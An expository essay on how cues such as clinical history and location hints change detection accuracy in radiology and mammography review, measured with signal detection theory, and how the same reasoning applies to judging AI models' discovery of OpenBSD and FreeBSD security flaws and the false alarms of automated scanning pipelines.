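Three of the experiments give enough detail to calculate d′. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992) showed seven readers 50 sets of limb X-rays, 30 of which had subtle fractures, with a note giving either a general description, such as "injured hand", or the exact site of the symptoms. *Graphic representation of clinical symptoms* (2014) tested a drawing that marked where the patient's foot hurt, using 126 examinations with one slight fracture each and 100 normal ones. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (Schön, Sinzig and colleagues, 2022) had three radiologists read CT scans from 64 patients with cancer and 20 without. They read the scans first with no history and then, at least three months later, with the information from the original request, minus any suspected diagnosis.

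| Experiment | Readers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb fractures, exact site given | 7 | 68% → 81% | 21% → 21% | 1.3 → 1.7 |
| Foot fractures, drawing of painful site | 7 | 67% → 73% | 7% → 6% | 1.9 → 2.2 |
| Primary tumours on CT, history from request | 3 | 73% → 83% | 8% → 2% | 2.0 → 3.1 |

In all three, hits rose and false alarms did not, so a lower criterion alone cannot explain the gains.

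The tumour study shows the largest gain, but its evidence is the weakest. Overall accuracy rose from 77% to 87%, but the false-alarm rate comes from only 60 readings of clean scans, in which false alarms fell from five to one. If there had still been five, d′ would have risen only to about 2.35. The reading with the history also always came second, by which time the reader who gained most, a trainee with one year of CT experience, had at least three more months of training. The trainee's hit rate rose from 64% to 81%. The two senior radiologists improved by 7 or 8 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. The hit rate rose from 63% to 89% for lung cancer but fell from 74% to 70% for liver cancer.

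Other experiments measured discriminability by the area under the ROC curve. McNeil and colleagues (1983) had four readers interpret 89 head CT scans twice, two weeks apart, and found that the history made them 3.3% more accurate. Song and colleagues (1992) found a larger gain with 109 X-rays and eight readers, whose average area rose from 0.75 to 0.84. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) summarises a 1997 experiment by Tudor's team that found a gain closer to McNeil's. Five radiologists' accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, with modestly more hits and fewer false alarms. Song's and Tudor's teams also had radiologists read the images without the history first.

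### When the history is evidence in itself

A rise in d′ does not prove that the radiologist saw more in the image, because the history alone may separate sick patients from healthy ones.

Bergamaschi, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Association between clinical history in the radiographic request and diagnostic accuracy*, had six veterinary radiologists read chest X-rays of 30 dogs with heart or lung disease and 30 healthy dogs. With the clinical history, correct diagnoses rose from 51% to 65% in the sick dogs and from 78% to 85% in the healthy ones, though the second increase could be due to chance. However, the researchers had excluded any healthy dog whose records mentioned a cough, laboured breathing or a heart murmur, so a reader could have sorted many of the dogs correctly from the histories alone.

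One of the sick dogs had a bruised lung. Without the history, five of the six radiologists called it pneumonia, but four of those five changed their answer to a bruise with the history. They had noticed the abnormal patch both times, so the history only helped them identify its cause. The researchers had also relied partly on a clear history of trauma to confirm bruised lungs, so the history given to the radiologists included some of the evidence used to establish the correct diagnosis.

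It is easy to calculate how much a history could add in this way. If the image and the history provide independent evidence, an ideal reader who combines them reaches

d′(both) = √[d′(image)² + d′(history)²]

If the image alone gives a d′ of 2 and the history alone gives 1, the combined d′ is √5, or about 2.24. The history raises d′ by 0.24, although the reader gets as much from the image as before.

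*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) proposes comparing the accuracy of the history plus a scan read with it against that of the history plus a scan read without it. This is a fairer comparison because a doctor who receives a scan report usually knows the history anyway and can combine the two. The study tested this on breast ultrasound, with an earlier breast X-ray serving as the history. When radiologists could see the X-ray, the area under the ROC curve for ultrasound was 4.6% higher. The difference became much smaller once the researchers combined the two tests in both conditions.

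This objection applies less to the fracture studies, because patients with normal X-rays can also have pain in a particular spot. A test of an AI reviewer can avoid it altogether by giving the same cues with clean and flawed files.

### Cues of place

In 1988, Berbaum's group ran one of the best-known tests of a place cue. Seven readers interpreted 40 limb X-rays twice, four months apart, and found subtle fractures significantly more accurately when the history gave the injury's location. *Clinical history and visual assessment of diagnostic tests in radiology* (Chilcote, 1990) reports that orthopaedic surgeons who took the same test relied on the history much more than the radiologists did.

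Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, studied how such a cue works. They used 40 chest images, half of which contained a faint simulated tumour. Trainee radiologists who searched freely for 15 seconds did no better than chance, with an ROC area of 0.50. When two short lines on a blank screen showed the trainees where to look before the image flashed for a fifth of a second, the area rose to 0.61. When a circle on the image also marked the region, it rose to 0.77. The tumour-free images had lines and circles too, so neither cue indicated whether there was a tumour.

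Two further experiments suggest that the circle worked in more than one way. Eye tracking showed that with the circle, 15% of the trainees' fixations landed directly on the tumour, compared with 8% without it, so the circle changed how they examined the region. The team also blanked out three quarters of the image outside the region. Without a circle, this cut false alarms from 43% to 29% and left hits almost unchanged, as one would expect if harmless structures nearby had been distracting the trainees. With a circle, blanking out the surroundings made little difference, apparently because the trainees were already ignoring them.

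In an earlier experiment by the same group, incomplete cues such as a dashed circle also raised hits, but they produced more false alarms than the complete circle did. An exact location therefore seems to improve discriminability, while an approximate one may work partly by making readers more willing to report something.

Telling readers where to look does not always help. In a 1996 study by von Kummer and colleagues, six readers looked for early signs of stroke on 45 head CT scans, knowing from the start that the patients had had strokes. Telling them which side of the body was weak, and so which half of the brain to suspect, made no significant difference. The readings with and without this cue were only 30 minutes apart, so memory may have hidden an effect. The cue also left readers with half the brain to search, which is a large area when the change is faint.

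### Cues of kind

A radiologist given a suspected diagnosis knows what to look for but still has to search the whole image. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986), in *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, gave six readers 43 chest X-rays with a wide range of abnormalities. The readers detected more with a correct suggested diagnosis than with none. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the suggested diagnosis improved perception itself, not just the decision about what to report. Castillo and colleagues left this study out of their synthesis because they doubted the reliability of its measurements and could not clearly tell cause from effect.

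A 1988 follow-up with 44 X-rays and six readers found that a tentative diagnosis helped with complex lesions but not with simple lung nodules. The evidence is weak because the team accepted results at the 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%. The result makes sense if the benefit comes from reducing target uncertainty. Radiologists already look for nodules on every chest X-ray, so the word "nodule" gives them little new information, whereas the name of a less common condition may direct them to signs they would not have considered.

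The same reasoning may explain the best-known negative result. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) had five readers interpret 247 chest X-rays and found that having the history made no significant difference, though it added about 6.5 seconds per case. According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, the readers had to look for three named conditions: nodules, collapsed lung, and disease of the lung's supporting tissue. The researchers had also removed from the histories anything that pointed to the condition in question. Berbaum and Franken objected that a history normally guides the search through a much wider range of possibilities. Cooperstein's readers were cued to the kinds of abnormality to look for whether or not they had the history, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a history adds to an open-ended reading.

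Cues about what kind of problem to look for also seem to matter less when the problem is obvious. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared scans whose requests mentioned a possible stroke with scans whose requests did not. On CT, where early strokes are faint, radiologists caught 52% of strokes when the request mentioned stroke and 38% when it didn't. On MRI, they caught about 95% either way. The two groups were different patients, though, and those whose doctors suspected a stroke may have had larger strokes.

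A question in the request can also change what radiologists consider worth mentioning. Aubin and colleagues (2010) asked six readers to review 79 MRI scans of the neck. None of them described an unusual course of the vertebral arteries until the request asked about it, and then all of them did. They may well have noticed it the first time and left it out of a report about something else. Observers with a low hit rate in uncued reading may therefore have noticed problems that they did not report.

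### Wrong and misleading histories

Experiments with false histories show the criterion moving more clearly. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) selected chest X-rays of children that were hard to classify and attached histories that either suggested bronchiolitis, a lung infection, or did not. On normal X-rays, the four readers reported significantly more signs of disease when the history suggested it. On X-rays of children who did have bronchiolitis, the history made no significant difference. The suggestion thus raised false alarms without raising hits, and overall performance fell slightly. (Castillo and colleagues list this study in their text among those where accuracy improved, although their own table records the decline.)

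Doubilet and Herman (1981) found that suggestive histories helped readers find real abnormalities but also led them to report false ones. The study used only seven chest X-rays, which contained eight subtle abnormalities. Readers caught 38% of the abnormalities with an unrelated history and 84% with one that hinted at the abnormality. They also reported nine false positives, all suggested by the history. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of a suggestive history, because the baseline was an unrelated history, which could have drawn attention elsewhere, rather than no history.

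*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, by Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, reports a test of 33 radiologists that balanced the order of the readings. The radiologists called more of the normal images abnormal when the histories raised their expectation of lung nodules. Boone and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 129 doctors at a medical conference judged views from inside the stomach without knowing that they were in a study. Two of the five cases were identical but came with different, deliberately misleading background information. Only 23% of the doctors gave both the same diagnosis.

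Errors in real requests can do similar damage. Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) compared CT reports written with only the patient's name, age and sex to reports written with the full request. The request changed 19 of 100 reports. Most changes were improvements, but in five cases the request contained wrong information, and in three of those the report became less accurate.

It is less clear whether a wrong history makes radiologists miss other things. In the 1986 study by Berbaum and colleagues, plausible but incorrect diagnoses caused very few false positives, and readers reported the actual abnormalities as accurately as they did without a prompt. Wrong cues about location were more harmful. Krupinski and colleagues added tumours just outside the marked region to half of their images and told four trainees to report tumours inside and outside it. The table compares the weaker cue (the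 two lines shown beforehand) with the lines plus the circle.

| Tumour's position | Cue | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Lines only | 59% | 44% | 0.4 |
| Inside the region | Lines and circle | 81% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Outside the region | Lines only | 35% | 16% | 0.6 |
| Outside the region | Lines and circle | 18% | 15% | 0.1 |

With the circle, the trainees rarely reported a tumour outside it, and only slightly more often when there was one than when there was not. This is close to the model in which a wrong cue leaves the observer with no evidence about the real problem. The drop in hits was statistically reliable, but the drop in the ROC area, from 0.62 to 0.56, was not. The images appeared only briefly while the trainees looked at the marked region, so they saw the outside tumours in peripheral vision. The circle would probably reduce detection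 less for a radiologist with time to look around the image.

A wrong diagnosis in the clinical history may do less harm than a wrong location, because the radiologist still has to look over the whole image to check the diagnosis and may find the real problem while doing so.

### Why the reviews are cautious

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted tests with and without clinical information. They accepted only studies that reported ROC curves or both hit rates and correct-rejection rates. Accuracy improved overall with clinical information, and it did not fall significantly in any study. But the benefit was smaller in the ten studies that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible information made up by researchers. They concluded only that the usual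 practice of reading tests with the history "seems justified", at least for the tests examined, and asked future researchers to report how accurate the histories were.

Whether a history is real or invented matters when applying these results, because an invented history can point straight to the abnormality, while a real one may be vague, wrong or about something else. Ridley's *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* reports on a remote-reading service that found no increase in errors when emergency cases came with poor histories.

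Castillo and colleagues also concluded that clinical information helps, but the 21 studies they found scored a median of 4 out of 9 for quality, and only one had a control group. The experiments differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results into an average effect. Only three of the 16 studies on accuracy reported hit rates and correct-rejection rates. For most of the others, readers could tell whether d′ had risen only if the study reported an ROC area.

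A later review by Yapp and colleagues covered 22 studies, of which 15 found an improvement, six no significant change and one a decline, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*. This count gives a study with three readers as much weight as one with 30, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. In two of the studies, the history helped readers mark the right location without improving their overall performance. A score based only on whether the reader called the image abnormal would not have shown that benefit.

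### Reading first without the history

If a history can both help and mislead, a radiologist could read the image without it, write down the findings, then read the history and look at the image again. The history cannot bias the first reading, and the written findings show which conclusions came from the image alone and which changed once the radiologist knew the history. *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (2021) urges people who report X-rays to have a deliberate strategy for when they consult the history, but it does not settle on one order.

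The main evidence against this order comes from Berbaum's group. In 1994, nine readers interpreted 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens three times. The ROC area was 0.675 without a history, 0.745 when readers got the history before viewing, and 0.693 when they got it only afterwards. The history helped when it came first, but the gain when it came afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance. It should have worked about equally well in either position if it only helped readers weigh what they had already seen, so most of its value seems to come while the radiologist is looking.

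Despite that result, a second look at the image may still help. In a 1990 experiment that Krupinski and colleagues describe, Kundel's team tracked radiologists' eyes during a first search for lung tumours, then showed them the image again with circles around the places they had looked at for more than a second. Hits were 20% higher and false alarms 27% lower than in a second look without circles. A late cue can therefore still help if it directs the radiologist back to a particular place. A written history is rarely that precise, so the radiologist would have to search the whole image again, which takes nearly as long as the first search.

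The radiologist also needs a rule for combining the two readings. Keeping every finding from both protects against a misleading history but keeps the false alarms from both as well. If each reading flags 5% of clean images and the errors are independent, together they flag 9.75%. Letting the second reading overrule the first avoids this increase, but the radiologist can then discard a correct finding because of a misleading history.

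## Finding a problem versus confirming a known one

When a doctor diagnoses a cancer, radiologists often go back to the patient's earlier scans to see whether it was already visible. They know that there is a cancer and often where it is, which no clinical history could have told the original reader. The original reader therefore had a much harder task, and being able to see the cancer in hindsight doesn't show that the original reader should have found it.

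People use the word "finding" for at least three tasks, listed here from the fewest cues to the most. In discovery, the observer looks through all the material and reports a problem that nobody has pointed out. In recognition, the observer gets the relevant part of the material and has to notice what is wrong with it. In verification, the observer gets a description of the problem and judges whether it is correct.

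Discovery takes several steps, and the observer has to succeed at every one:

P(discovery) = P(examines the right place) × P(recognises the problem there) × P(keeps it in the final report)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. An observer who examines the right place 60% of the time, recognises the problem there 95% of the time and then reports it 70% of the time will discover it in only 40% of attempts. A test that shows the observer where to look measures only the 95% recognition rate.

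### Looking back at missed breast cancers

Breast screening programmes have long experience with this gap because they review their interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening mammogram (a breast X-ray) and before the next one is due. Houssami and Hunter report in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (2017) that reviewers class about 20–25% of interval cancers as missed, meaning that the cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram. Most of the rest were not visible, and some showed only "minimal signs", slight changes that would not necessarily justify calling the woman back.

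Reviews differ in how much the reviewers know. In a blinded review, they read the old mammograms mixed with normal ones, without knowing which women developed cancer. In a partly informed review, they know that a case was an interval cancer but not where the cancer was. In an informed review, they also have the mammogram taken at diagnosis, which shows where the cancer was.

Three studies each applied different review designs to a single set of cancers. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) used 231 interval cancers from the Norwegian programme, 117 cancers found at screening and 373 normal cases. Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007), in *Interval breast cancers in screening*, had six radiologists read 20 interval cancers and 80 normal mammograms three times, with more information each time. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A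 True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, mixed 21 old interval cancers into the daily work of three radiologists, who did not know about the review, and compared the results with those of an ordinary blinded review of the same films.

| Share of interval cancers classed as missed | Hidden in daily work | Blinded | Partly informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 231 cancers | – | 20–23% | – | 34–36% |
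| Three readings, 20 cancers | – | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Daily work, 21 cancers | 14% | 29% | – | – |

In the Norwegian study, reviewers working individually classed 46 cancers as missed in the blinded review and 83 in the informed review. The images were the same, so the extra 37 came from what the reviewers knew.

Even a blinded reviewer usually has a cue. In the ordinary review that Gordon and colleagues used for comparison, 18–20% of the mammograms came from women with interval cancers, and the readers knew it was a special review. In routine screening, well under 1% of cases have cancer. The difference between 14% and 29% is only three cancers, so it could easily be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as Evans and colleagues' finding that radiologists miss more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

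A count of misses should also be compared with a false-alarm rate. The radiologists in Ciatto and colleagues' study classed 24% of interval cancers as screening errors in the blinded review, but they also classed an average of 19% of normal mammograms as errors. A flag from a blinded reviewer is therefore weak evidence that the original reader should have acted.

The newest comparison seems to contradict the older ones. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) used both blinded and informed review on examinations from To-Be 1, a Norwegian trial of three-dimensional mammography. Five outside radiologists reviewed examinations that had preceded 19 interval cancers and 91 cancers found at the next screening round. In the blinded review, 10.5% of the interval cancers and 42.9% of the next-round cancers counted as missed, compared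 with 5.3% and 18.7% in the informed review.

The reversal comes from how the two reviews defined a missed cancer. In the blinded review, a cancer counted as missed if at least two of the five radiologists scored its site 2 or more out of 5, where 2 means "probably benign". At least two radiologists also gave such a score to 47.8% of the examinations from women whose next screening was normal. In the informed review, a cancer counted as missed only if the panel agreed that the finding was obvious. The panel also did not re-examine the 53 cancers that all five radiologists had scored as normal, so knowing the location could not turn any of those into misses.

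If the blinded review had required a score of at least 3 from at least three radiologists, its figures would have been 5.3% and 15.4%, almost the same as in the informed review.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening*, examined the original readers' records from the Norwegian programme, in which two radiologists score each examination independently. Both readers had scored the mammogram as normal in 79% of the interval cancers that an informed panel later classed as missed. They may both have made the same mistake, or a change that looked obvious to the panel may have been one of many faint irregularities to someone who did not know the outcome. The panel's verdicts were not purely hindsight, though, since at least one original reader had marked something in 21% of the "missed" interval cancers, compared with 8% of those in which the panel saw nothing.

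Many cancers leave some trace that a fully informed reviewer can find. Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues (2020), in *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, examined 1,225 cancers found at screening. They classed 22% as missed on the mammogram taken two years earlier and another 32% as showing minimal signs on it. They concluded that visible findings on the earlier mammogram did not necessarily mean that screening had failed.

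Researchers can make the same mistake when they evaluate AI. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI system on earlier mammograms from 119 Swiss cases of interval cancer. In 82 of these cases, radiologists looking back found no abnormality that warranted further tests. The AI system gave 11 of the 82 (13.4%) a score of at least 50 out of 100, which Subelack and colleagues took as a sign that it could improve screening. But 13.4% of mammograms in a cancer-free reference group also scored at least 50, so at this threshold the system did no better on those 82 cases than random flagging would have. It did much better on the 37 cancers that the radiologists judged potentially missed, where 51.4% reached that score.

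### How Anthropic found the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws

A similar dispute arose over software in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. Other companies soon reported that much cheaper models could also detect the flaws.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, in each run, put an AI agent in an isolated environment with the software and its source code. Anthropic gave the agent a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The agent could read the code, run the program and test its suspicions before reporting a bug or saying there was none.

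Anthropic told each agent to focus on a different file so that the agents wouldn't keep finding the same bugs. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another agent received each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and important. Human experts then checked the most serious ones.

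So the agents did have cues. Each was told to look for a security flaw and which file to concentrate on. But writing these cues didn't require knowing about a flaw, so Anthropic could use them on software whose flaws were still unknown.

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. For the same reason, the cost of running a cheap model on the function that contains the bug is a poor guide to the cost of finding the bug without knowing where it is.

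Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits when people think highly of them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that critics accused the company of stoking fear to keep attention on Mythos until it had enough computing capacity to offer the model more widely.

### What AISLE and Semgrep tested

AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities using models from several developers. It therefore benefits if customers believe Fort's conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model. Semgrep makes conventional code-scanning tools, and it concluded that language models work best when such tools first choose the code for them to examine. Semgrep's founder disclosed the company's line of business in Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), which argued that existing models could not easily match Mythos.

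AISLE's tests measured whether models could recognize a bug when given the function that contained it. All eight models flagged the FreeBSD function, but the OpenBSD function was much harder. Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints such as "consider wraparound behavior", which is directly relevant to the OpenBSD bug. Even so, only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, described the whole bug, and Qwen3 32B called the code secure. Fort calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

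Semgrep gave five models the whole FreeBSD file and then only the function with the flaw, eight times each. The table shows how many runs ended with a model naming the right function as its main finding.

| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
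| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 0 to 4 of 8 (Semgrep's figures conflict) |

Naming the right function is easy when there is only one, but Semgrep reports that the first three models also identified what the flaw was every time. With the whole file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting a different bug.

Semgrep summarizes these results more pessimistically than they warrant, stating that no model reliably found either flaw from the function alone. That is roughly true of the OpenBSD bug, but four of the five models found the FreeBSD flaw from the function alone. Semgrep bases its claim that a precise description makes detection reliable on AISLE's results, not on a test of its own.

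The agent software around a model may matter too. The security company Vidoc ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Opus 4.6 had missed the same bug in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. The agent's tools may explain why Opus 4.6 did better in Vidoc's test, or Vidoc may have divided up the code more helpfully.

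Semgrep's tables contain no repaired code, so they report hits but not false alarms. In AISLE's test, two thirds of the runs on the repaired FreeBSD function produced false alarms, and GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the function every time. The models' most common argument was that a length could be negative, which is impossible for the type of number the code uses.

Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of Java code that seems to pass a user's input into a database query but discards it. Most called the code vulnerable. Only one of the 13 Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, clearly got it right, although a few others came close.

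Comparisons can also be unfair when some observers have broader tasks than others. In August 2026, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws of one type that each found. But Mythos ran in a product that looks for many types of flaw, so its low rank may partly reflect that broader search.

### Can a pipeline give every function the same cue?

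Critics objected that AISLE had shown its models where to look. Fort replied that a well-designed system would do this anyway. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A cheap model recognises the flaw when it gets the right function and some background.
2. A pipeline can cheaply give the model every function in a program, with similar background for each.
3. The model will therefore receive the flawed function, even if nobody knows which one it is.
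4. So the model will flag the flaw, and a skill that it showed only with a cue becomes a skill that works without one.

The first three steps are plausible for the FreeBSD flaw. A model could work out the background in Fort's prompt from the surrounding code, without knowing about the flaw.

The fourth step doesn't account for false flags. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and the model flags 1% of the clean ones. Even if it catches the flaw, it also produces about 100 false flags. At the false-alarm rate in AISLE's test of repaired code, it would produce more than 6,600. Most clean functions should be easier to recognize as clean than repaired ones, which look almost exactly like flawed code, but the rate would have to be much lower to make the number of flags manageable.

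A stricter threshold would shorten the list but also reduce the number of hits. The table shows by how much for models with a d′ of 2 and 4 on single functions, assuming the normal distributions of signal detection theory.

| False flags in 10,000 functions | False-alarm rate | Hit rate, d′ = 2 | Hit rate, d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 14% | 82% |
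| 1 | 0.01% | 4% | 61% |

A model with a d′ of 2 looks respectable when tested on single functions, but it is nearly useless in a sweep of 10,000 unless somebody can check hundreds of flags. With a d′ of 4, the sweep works well. Whether cued skill carries over to a sweep therefore depends on how well the model separates flawed from clean functions and on how many flags people can check, and a perfect hit rate on one known flaw doesn't measure either.

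A second check can shorten the list of flags if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. A check that removed 90% of false flags and kept 90% of true ones would cut 100 false flags to 10. But asking the same model again may achieve little, because a model can repeat its mistake, as three models did when they flagged the repaired function every time.

Running the program gives better evidence. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can detect them while the program runs. Anthropic had earlier sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. A reviewer looking for a flawed argument in a scientific paper has no standard tool that can detect one.

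A pipeline can attach a general hint such as "consider wraparound behavior" to every function, but it also needs similar hints for other kinds of flaw. Applying 50 hints to 10,000 functions would take 500,000 checks, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about 5,000 false flags. The sweep cannot include a precise description of which comparison goes wrong and why, because no one can write that description before finding the bug. Sweeping isolated functions also misses flaws that become visible only when a reviewer reads several functions together.

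### AISLE's full pipeline

In *System Over Model*, Fort tested the idea with a deliberately simple scanner. For each file, a model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model looks for bugs, using prompts tuned to common memory errors. It then rechecks each finding over several rounds, when it can search the rest of the code but cannot run the program.

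Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Six models each ran three times on each version. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. This false-alarm rate counts only reports of that flaw, so the models may have reported other flaws that did not exist.

Three of the models had also taken the earlier test on the isolated function, where they had nine hits in nine runs and four false alarms in nine. With the scanner, they had six hits and one false alarm. A stricter threshold would lower both counts, but the scanner also had a harder task because it started from a whole file. Nine runs are too few to tell how much of the change came from the threshold and how much from the harder task.

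Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings remained after rechecking, roughly one per hundred files. He ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

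This was real discovery, since nobody had told the scanner where the new bugs were. But it does not give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many other bugs the kernel contains. When Fort reran six models on the file with the 26-year-old bug, they found it in 17 of 19 runs, but he had chosen that bug because his scanner had already found it. The scanner did worse on flaws that AISLE had already found by other means. It reliably detected only a handful of 15 such flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

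Fort argues that scanning a whole directory gives the same result as scanning only the file with the flaw, because the scanner treats each file separately. That is true of the scan itself, but somebody then reviews a list of only 30 or 40 findings, and findings from other files can keep the flaw off that list.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar, who sells a course on this kind of work, ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files, including the one with the FreeBSD flaw. With the model Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates, and 30 survived rechecking. clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the FreeBSD flaw. The model had dismissed that flaw during the initial scan, before any rechecking, based on a safety check that the code does not contain. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings survived. The FreeBSD flaw reached rechecking, but it was rated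 valid in one round and uncertain in two, so the scanner dropped it.

Both failures were partly bad luck. Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 runs when clearbluejar reran it on the single file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept the flaw in 11 of 14 runs when the rechecking was repeated. But clearbluejar knew which file to run again. Someone searching for an unknown flaw would have to repeat the scan on every file, which would also produce more false findings.

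clearbluejar then added a stage that asked whether an outsider could actually reach the suspicious code. It cut the 30 findings to 5 and the 21 to 4, and it kept the FreeBSD flaw in five out of five tests. Since clearbluejar already knew that the filter had to keep this flaw, it still needs a test on flaws that its designer has not seen.

New flaws that a software project confirms are better evidence of discovery. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counts three FreeBSD security advisories from spring 2026 that credit AISLE and three that credit Carlini, who used Claude. All six concern different flaws, so AISLE and Carlini each reported problems that the other did not. However, the advisories don't record how many false findings each had to discard.

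## What is missed after a first finding

A reviewer that finds one real flaw in a file still has to check for others. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that they can report one abnormality on an image and overlook a second. They call this satisfaction of search, and psychologists call it subsequent search misses. The term applies only when an observer misses a target more often after finding another in the same image than when that target is the only one there. In inattentional blindness, by contrast, the assigned task directs attention elsewhere, whether or not the observer has found anything.

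### The same target, with and without another

Counting misses in images with several abnormalities does not show that finding one causes radiologists to miss another. An X-ray with two fractures may come from a badly injured patient whose images are harder to read, and the second fracture may be one that radiologists often miss even when it is the only one.

*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes the control that Berbaum's group introduced in 1990. The group made two versions of each chest X-ray, one showing only the patient's real abnormality and the other the same image with a simulated lung nodule added. If radiologists detect the real abnormality less well in the second version, the nodule must be the cause.

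Even with identical images, a careless analysis can make the effect appear. Suppose an observer always finds the obvious target and finds the faint one in 60 of 100 images, whether or not the obvious one is present. In 20 of those 60 images, the observer happens to find the faint target first. An analyst who keeps only the images in which the obvious target was found first throws out 20 hits and no misses. That leaves 40 hits in 80 images, so the hit rate seems to fall from 60% to 50%. In 2020, Becker and colleagues published a correction that calculates the hit rate independent detection would give after the same selection (here 50%) and counts only a shortfall below that rate as the effect.

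### Early stopping, perceptual set and depleted resources

Tuddenham (1962) and Smith (1967) proposed that radiologists stop searching too soon because they are satisfied once they find an abnormality that makes sense of the image.

For about 30 years, nobody tested the idea that radiologists miss abnormalities because they stop searching after finding one. In 1991, Berbaum's group timed radiologists as they read chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there, but they spent just as long on the image. In 1998, the group tracked eye movements and found that radiologists also looked at the real abnormalities for just as long with the nodule as without it. Wolfe took Berbaum's work as a refutation of early stopping, although he thought early stopping might still cause some of the misses.

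However, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Satisfaction of search* that total reading time is a poor test. It includes the time a radiologist spends examining and reporting the nodule, which can hide a shorter search of everything else. In 2013, Berbaum's group found that readers of chest CT scans, most of them trainees, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices.

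A second explanation is perceptual set, in which finding one target makes the observer more likely to notice similar targets and overlook different ones. Biggs and colleagues (2015) tested this with simulated baggage scans and nearly 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when these shared a colour or category with the first, and fewest when the two targets were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so perceptual set cannot be the only cause.

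The third explanation is that a found target uses up attention or memory. Cain and Mitroff (2013) removed each target from the display once people had found it, and people missed the second target less often. In a later experiment, Cain's team stopped the search at the first finding and showed the same display again a few trials later without the found target. People then detected the remaining target as often as when it had been the only target from the start. This experiment does not isolate memory as the cause, because the second showing also gave people a fresh search, which would also reduce misses caused by stopping early.

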